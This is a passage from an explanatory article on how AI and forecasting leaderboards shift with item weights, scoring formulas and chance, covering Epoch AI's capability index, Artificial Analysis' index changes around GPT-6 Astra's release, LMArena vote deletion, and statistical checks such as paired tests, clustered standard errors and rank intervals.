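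The top two models were therefore practically tied. The two deleted votes were the most damaging ones that a deliberate search could find, and deleting two at random would hardly ever change which model came first. Still, a vendor that advertises first place on such a margin is claiming only a very small lead. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert voters and carefully written prompts, were more robust to deleted votes.

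LMArena has apparently not replied to the finding. It already publishes confidence intervals on its leaderboard, and in the August 2024 ranking it placed one model below another only if their intervals did not overlap.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Means and win rates are hard to use when models have taken different tests. The research organisation Epoch AI addresses this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and co-wrote, although Epoch AI runs the index independently.

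The ECI adapts item response theory, which education researchers use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))],

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities at once from the table of results, and sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

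Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and difficulties of 140 and 155. A model that scores 62% on the easier one has an estimated capability of 140 + ln(0.62/0.38) ÷ 0.1 = 145. A model that scores 40% on the harder one has an estimated capability of 155 + ln(0.40/0.60) ÷ 0.1 = 151, so it ranks higher. As with ForecastBench's adjustment, the comparison relies on other models scored on both benchmarks.

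The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models near its own level. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points between scores of 20% and 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Models rated 164 and 166 would score 98.0% and 98.7% on ARC-AGI according to the formula, so the test can barely distinguish the leading models any more.

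Adding a new model can change the order of existing models in the ECI, even though no one sets the weights by hand. If two models each win one of two equally difficult and equally noisy tests by the same margin, the winner of the test with the steeper slope gets the higher ECI. The estimated slopes depend on every model's results, so adding a model can change them. Epoch AI acknowledges that ECI values may shift slightly for models whose own data have not changed.

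The ranking also depends on which scores are included. Some come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones, so Epoch AI adds its own tests and results from independent leaderboards. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and the current method counts only scores between 10% and 90% towards that minimum. Epoch AI reports a 90% interval for each estimate.

### Nine tests and their weights

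Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method, a weighted average. The fifth version of its Intelligence Index, announced on October 27, weights four categories equally (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
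| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Artificial Analysis publishes the weight of each test in its index, so readers can see what counts, and adding a model does not change the other models' scores. A test's influence also depends on how its results are converted to a score. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects with a 15% weight, produces ratings like LMArena's, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A gain of 90 rating points therefore adds 4.5 points to the test score and 0.7 to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double both gains, even with the same 15% weight.

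A component with 5% of the index's weight may determine which of two leading models ranks higher. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate, so a model that refused every question would still get 5 index points. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on the index and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59. Carbon got 4.5 points from the hallucination component, with a rate of 11%. If Opus 5.5 answers about 66% of the questions correctly, its net score of 48 implies a hallucination rate of 53%, which would give it 2.4 points. Removing the component and scaling up the other weights would then put Opus 5.5 ahead, by about 59.6 to 58.5.

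Artificial Analysis does not appear to have published a test of how its ranking changes with the weights. Its indices for particular industries offer partial evidence, since they combine many of the same tests with different weights. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the main index. Fable 5.1 led on the indices for finance (56 to 55), law (60 to 59), strategy (60 to 57) and health (58 to 52).

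### GPT-6 Astra's first week

Changes to the index in September 2026 had a larger effect, because Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests just as a new model appeared. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3 and scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index, which placed it eighth of 202 entries according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. The company moved to version 4.2 the next day and to version 4.3 within a week.

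| Index version | Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra against Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 0 | 5 points behind |
| 4.2 | 4 | Behind |
| 4.3 | 6 | Level |

Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, and dropped a science test on which leading models had nearly reached the maximum. Astra scored 33.2% on GDP.pdf and Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%, which gave Astra a 0.7-point advantage at the test's 10% weight. Version 4.3 added a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra scored 59.1% on it, Fable 5.1 scored 52.0% and Sol scored 39.9%. This gave Astra another 0.7 points over Fable 5.1 and 1.9 points over Sol.

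Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had planned the new tests for months and held them back to keep the index stable during earlier launches. There are good reasons for the new tests, which are harder and more often private. But the company chose the date of the change after seeing Astra's results, and a reader who checked the index on September 3 and September 9 would have formed quite different opinions of the same model.

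Changing the graders had affected the ranking much less. In August the company replaced the language models that grade three of the tests, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the ranking stayed largely the same.

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index again replaced several tests and raised the share of the index based on private questions or answers to 60%. The gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Developers of open-weight models may have tuned them more closely to public tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence of that. But the new version also introduced harder tests at the same time, which could have widened the gap without any tuning.

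A model's place on the index also depends on how long it may reason and how refusals are handled. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores from 43 at low reasoning effort to 57 at the highest setting, a wider range than the gap between the best closed and open-weight models. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on the index when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the prompts it had declined. Its standing dropped significantly on tests that counted refusals as failures.

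### The leading models on both indices

Epoch AI's index (ECI) put Astra ahead of Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis had Astra behind or level. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives ECI scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, Astra's 2-point lead over Fable 5.1 would correspond to a time horizon about a third longer.

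The leading model depended on the subject. Epoch AI also calculates the index for single fields. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. A single number can't express both results, and a benchmark collection with more software tests and fewer mathematics tests could have reversed the overall order.

By November both developers had newer models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first as of November 17, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. Astra had gained 5 points on its predecessor, which puts it at about 62, two ahead of Carbon. The ECI, which uses different tests and mathematics, has the same top two models, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

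A third selection of tests puts GPT-6.2 Astra first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, biology and law. They rated Astra poor at software engineering, but that is only one of the 11 fields. Coding makes up a quarter of Artificial Analysis' index, which may partly explain why Fable 5.2 leads there.

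Rankings based on human votes have sometimes matched the test-based indices and sometimes differed from them. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 led the Intelligence Index, while Claude Opus models held the top places in most of LMArena's rankings. In July, The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 led LMArena's text, code and agent rankings as well as all six of Artificial Analysis' industry indices.

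## Why the rankings changed and how to test a ranking

The table groups the main cases by the most likely cause of the change. Bold marks an order or leader that stayed the same.

| Case | What varied | Effect on the order | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-competition | RMSE instead of other measures | Bayesian method first instead of mediocre | Item weights |
| M5 | Average rank over equally weighted series instead of the official score | Runner-up falls to 48th | Item weights |
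| FluSight, 2022–23 | Logarithms instead of raw counts | One model rises from 18th to 6th | Item weights |
| Artificial Analysis index, September 2026 | New tests | GPT-6 Astra goes from 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 to level | Item weights |
| GIFT-Eval | Geometric mean instead of average rank | New leader; one entry rises from 43rd to 7th | Averaging, perhaps chance for the leader |
| Early HELM | Removal of a low-ranked model | Leader could change | Averaging (win rates) |
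| Ten public forecasters | Log score instead of Brier | One person falls from 3rd to last | Formula |
| AA-Omniscience | Penalty for wrong answers | Claude Fable 5.1 falls from 1st to 3rd | Formula |
| Prophet Arena | Betting returns instead of Brier | Claude Opus 4.1 rises from 10th to 1st | Formula and chance |
| ForecastBench market questions | Difficulty adjustment | Superforecasters move from behind the market to ahead | Different question sets |
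| Metaculus, spring 2026 | Average score instead of total | One bot rises from 15th to 5th | Different question sets |
| M-competition, 18 series | Six error measures | Rank correlations average 0.34 | Largely chance |
| Brier-trained and log-trained models | Log score instead of Brier | Top two swap | Largely chance |
| METR time horizons | 80% success instead of 50% | 2nd and 3rd swap | Probably chance |
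| Chatbot Arena | Removal of two votes | Top two swap | Chance (a near-tie) |
| European COVID-19 hub | Logarithms instead of raw counts | **Same leader**, others move | Item weights |
| Humanity's First Exam | 16 right tries instead of one | **Same leader**, two neighbouring pairs swap | Formula |
| Three time-series benchmarks | Six scores | **TimesFM-3 first on all** | None needed |
| ForecastBench | Brier Index instead of Brier score | **Same order** | None possible |
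| ForecastBench, 25 rounds | Market's score subtracted | **Same order** | None possible |

Changes in item weights caused several of the largest shifts in rank. Changing the scoring formula mattered most when the new formula rewarded something different, such as profit or caution about guessing. None of the ranking changes in the table came from changing the baseline alone.

An unchanged order is evidence of a robust ranking only if the order could have changed. Subtracting the market's score could not have changed the order, so the agreement afterwards does not show that the ranking is robust. TimesFM-3's lead on all six scores is better evidence, because it could have lost that lead on any of them.

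### Six checks

An organiser or a sceptical reader can test a ranking in this order:

1. Choose the main score from the decision that the ranking will serve, and publish the choice before seeing results.
2. Test the differences between close entrants on the same questions, treating related questions as a group.
3. Bootstrap the ranks for a first look, then report a range of ranks for each entrant.
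4. Score everything again with a second proper rule and a second baseline.
5. Remove the items that help the leader most, and count how many it takes to change the order.
6. Rank the entrants again on separate halves of data that nobody used to choose the score or tune an entrant.

### Starting from the decision

In 1884 J. P. Finley, a US Army sergeant, tried to predict tornadoes. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) gives the results of 934 forecasts. Finley was right 98.2% of the time, but always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.5% of the time. However, Finley predicted 11 of the 14 tornadoes, with 14 false alarms. His forecasts were better than always forecasting "no tornado" for anyone who considers a missed tornado worse than about 1.3 false alarms (14 ÷ 11).

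Armstrong would ask forecasters only for unbiased forecasts with good estimates of their uncertainty, and leave planners to judge how much each kind of error matters. This works for using a forecast, because each planner can apply their own judgment. But anyone ranking forecasters still has to choose how to weigh false alarms against misses.

Choosing a scoring rule early matters because people adjust their standards to fit a preference. Armstrong describes asking 17 business students whether they would confirm a nominee to the US Supreme Court, and then how likely it was that the nominee had lied under oath. Their median answer to the second question was 45%, compared with 92% among 46 students who had not been asked to vote first. The groups were small and may have differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence about how people judge forecasts.

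### Paired tests and related questions

Two models usually find many of the same questions hard. Comparing their separate margins of error ignores this and makes the gap between them look less certain than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question instead. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores, the standard error (SE) of the gap is

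√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B).

If two models' scores each have a standard error of 2 points and their correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the difference between the scores is 2.0 points. Ignoring the correlation would give 2.8 points.

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a version for forecasts over time in 1995. The analyst calculates the difference *d* between two forecasters' scores in each period, then divides the average difference by its standard error. Because neighbouring periods are often alike, the variance of that average includes covariances:

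variance of the average ≈ (*γ*₀ + 2*γ*₁ + 2*γ*₂ + …) ÷ *T*,

where *T* is the number of periods, *γ*₀ is the variance of *d* and *γ*ₖ is the covariance between differences *k* periods apart. In practice, analysts include only nearby periods and give less weight to the more distant ones. In a large sample, a ratio beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The test works with squared errors, log scores or any other score that gives a number for each period.

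*Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) uses this test to compare market prices with official forecasts for several US cities. New York and Philadelphia often share the same weather, so counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence. The paper therefore averages the differences across cities into one number per day.

Questions about the same event need similar treatment. Suppose forecasters A and B answer 12 questions, three about each of four elections. The table gives B's squared error minus A's, so positive numbers favour A.

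| Election | Difference on each question | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.03, −0.02, −0.01 | −0.02 |

A leads by 0.03 on average. If the 12 questions were independent, the standard error would be 0.0096 and the 95% interval would run from 0.009 to 0.051, so A would seem clearly better. But the answers within each election are correlated, which leaves little more than four independent results. The four election averages have a standard deviation of 0.036, so the standard error is 0.036 ÷ √4 = 0.018. With only four results, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way, from −0.027 to 0.087. Because this interval includes zero, A's lead is no longer statistically significant.

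The correction can be just as large on real tests. Miller calculated clustered standard errors, which account for related questions, on two reading tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34. On RACE-H, it raised the standard error by only about a tenth.

Miller also calculates that a test needs 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap between two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Those assumptions imply a variance of 1/12 for the differences between their scores, not the 1/9 that Miller uses, so the test needs only about 730 questions. If answers vary from one try to the next, repeating each question also makes smaller gaps detectable. On a test of 198 questions, ten tries instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable gap from about 13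 points to about 7.

### What counts as one result

The right way to group questions depends on what the ranking is meant to show. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) analysed 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate result, the models' ranks were clearly distinct. When they treated each subject as one result, the models' ranges of possible ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. Treating each wording as one result gave clear ranks again, so the choice of subjects mattered more than the wording of the prompt.

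NIST's *New Report*, published by the US standards agency in February 2026, calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. A developer who wants to claim that a model is better at law, not just at one set of law questions, needs to use the margin of error for generalized accuracy, which is wider.

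Adding questions to a test does not remove error that comes from the grader. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied a safety test in which language models graded 141 answers. The choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 17%. In this test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct ones were about two to three times as large. Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error of the safety score by 49%, at nine times the cost.

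### Ranges of ranks

A set of paired tests gives each entrant a range of possible ranks. An entrant's best possible rank is one plus the number of entrants that the tests show to be better, and its worst is the total number of entrants minus the number shown to be worse. In a field of ten, if the tests show that two entrants are better than a model and five are worse, the model ranks between 3rd and 5th.

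The tests must be corrected for how many there are, and the size of the correction depends on the claim. As *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains, a range for one model's rank uses only the comparisons that involve that model, which is nine in a field of ten. Ranges that hold for all ten models at once must cover all 45 pairs, so they are usually wider. Someone who picks the winner from the results and then asks how secure its place is needs the wider ranges. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops such ranges for rankings based on human feedback. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates much of the work by testing every pair of models, correcting for the number of tests and resampling related questions together.

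The bootstrap is simpler, but its ranges can be badly wrong when entrants are equally good. If three models tie for first, each one's range should include 1st, 2nd and 3rd. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap ranges contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them. Ranges from paired tests contained the true ranks 98% of the time even with ties. Near-ties at the top are common on AI leaderboards, so the bootstrap is better for a first look than for a published claim.

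Neuhof and Benjamini also calculate a range for a model's rank on a task it has not been tested on. In their simulations, adding tasks did not narrow this range, because more data improves the estimate of how much a model's rank varies between tasks but does not reduce that variation.

Checking a leaderboard repeatedly also raises the chance of a false ranking. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and recalculated ordinary 95% ranges 200 times as results arrived. In 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test, at least one of those checks wrongly put one model above another. An organiser who stops collecting results as soon as the order looks clear will often stop at one of these errors.

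The solution uses imaginary bets. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly stakes part of it on model A outscoring model B on the next question. If A is no better than B, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however often anyone checks. For several models, the method tests every possible order and rejects any order once the bets against it have grown to an average of $20. It reports only what all the remaining orders share. In the same simulation, it made an error in 1.6% of runs.

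Khosravi and Huo also tried the method on the 20 highest-scoring models from a public leaderboard. On MMLU, it had established half of the true pairwise orderings by the halfway point and 99% by the end. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, it had established none by the halfway point and 82% by the end. The guarantee covers only the questions on each benchmark, and the organisers must fix the list of models in advance. ForecastBench and LMArena keep adding models, so they could not use the method unchanged.

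On very large benchmarks, even trivial gaps between models become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin, such as 2 percentage points on MMLU, and counting one model as better only if a statistical test shows that its lead exceeds the margin.

### Second scores, influential items and new data

A second proper scoring rule is most informative when it gives weight to different decisions from the first, but it cannot reverse the ranking of two models whose loss curves do not cross. A second baseline can show that the models are weak as a group even when it cannot change their ranking. For example, a model can beat all the others and still predict little better than the base rate, which is how often such events happen. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, compares each pair of models on the questions both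 answered and each model with the base rate.

An analyst can find the questions that most influence an average score by sorting them by the score gap between the top two entrants and removing those that most favour the leader. In the opening example of 20 events, removing the one that did not happen puts the 99.9% forecaster first on both scores. That event should still be counted, because it is the only evidence of that forecaster's overconfidence. The analyst should check influential questions for mistakes and report how many removals it took to change the order.

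Ratings based on votes are harder to check, because deleting one vote can change every rating. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) use an approximation to find the most influential votes, then delete them and recalculate the ratings exactly. Any reversal they report is therefore real, but the search can miss others. The search took less than three minutes for about 50,000 votes on a personal computer.

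Decisions to exclude data need the same scrutiny. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* leaves out 14% of observations because of the state of the market's quotes. Including them reduced the market's advantage over one official forecast from 10–11% to 8–9%, but the advantage remained significant.

Comparing rankings from random halves of the questions is a weak test when one event affects many questions, because a forecaster who gambled on an election result could be lucky in both halves. Paleka and colleagues recommend separate test periods, with a new forecast date as well as new outcome dates. Otherwise the same election could still determine both rankings.

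### One headline score or several

The main argument for one fixed score is Armstrong and Collopy's worry that people will otherwise pick a flattering one. If two forecasters are equally good and an analyst compares them on five unrelated scores at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one score shows a significant difference. Real scores overlap, so the risk is usually smaller, but other choices add to it. Messing cites a study of text labelling by language models in which choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of significant results.

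With a single score, entrants also know what to aim for. This matters a great deal for point forecasts and for tests that penalise wrong answers, where the best response depends on the score. It matters less when choosing among strictly proper rules, because honest probabilities are the best response under all of them.

A single score can hide a serious fault. For example, time-series leaderboards that stop at the 10% quantile do not show whether a model fails to forecast rarer shortages. Paleka and colleagues want the Brier score, log score and calibration reported together, and would add a measure such as market profit for any system that does best on all three.

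Requiring a win on every score prevents cherry-picking, and it needs no correction for the number of scores, because one lucky result is not enough to win. But many comparisons would end without a winner. In the papal conclave example, the better-informed forecaster would not win under this rule, despite losing only on calibration.

Armstrong recommends deciding in advance which measure is most relevant, concentrating on it, and reporting the others too. If the organisers also name the secondary scores in advance, nobody can add a flattering one later. The main score decides the order, and the others show where that order might mislead. This takes more work, since each secondary score needs its own margin of error, and it cannot stop a developer from advertising a win on a secondary score. It also cannot make up for a badly chosen main score. Organisers who need to replace the main score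 can announce the date beforehand and publish both the old and new rankings for a while. Artificial Analysis could have done this when it changed its index in the week of GPT-6 Astra's release.

A contest with a prize needs a single deciding score so that entrants know what they are competing for. Public benchmarks have users with different needs, so reporting secondary scores is usually worth the extra work.
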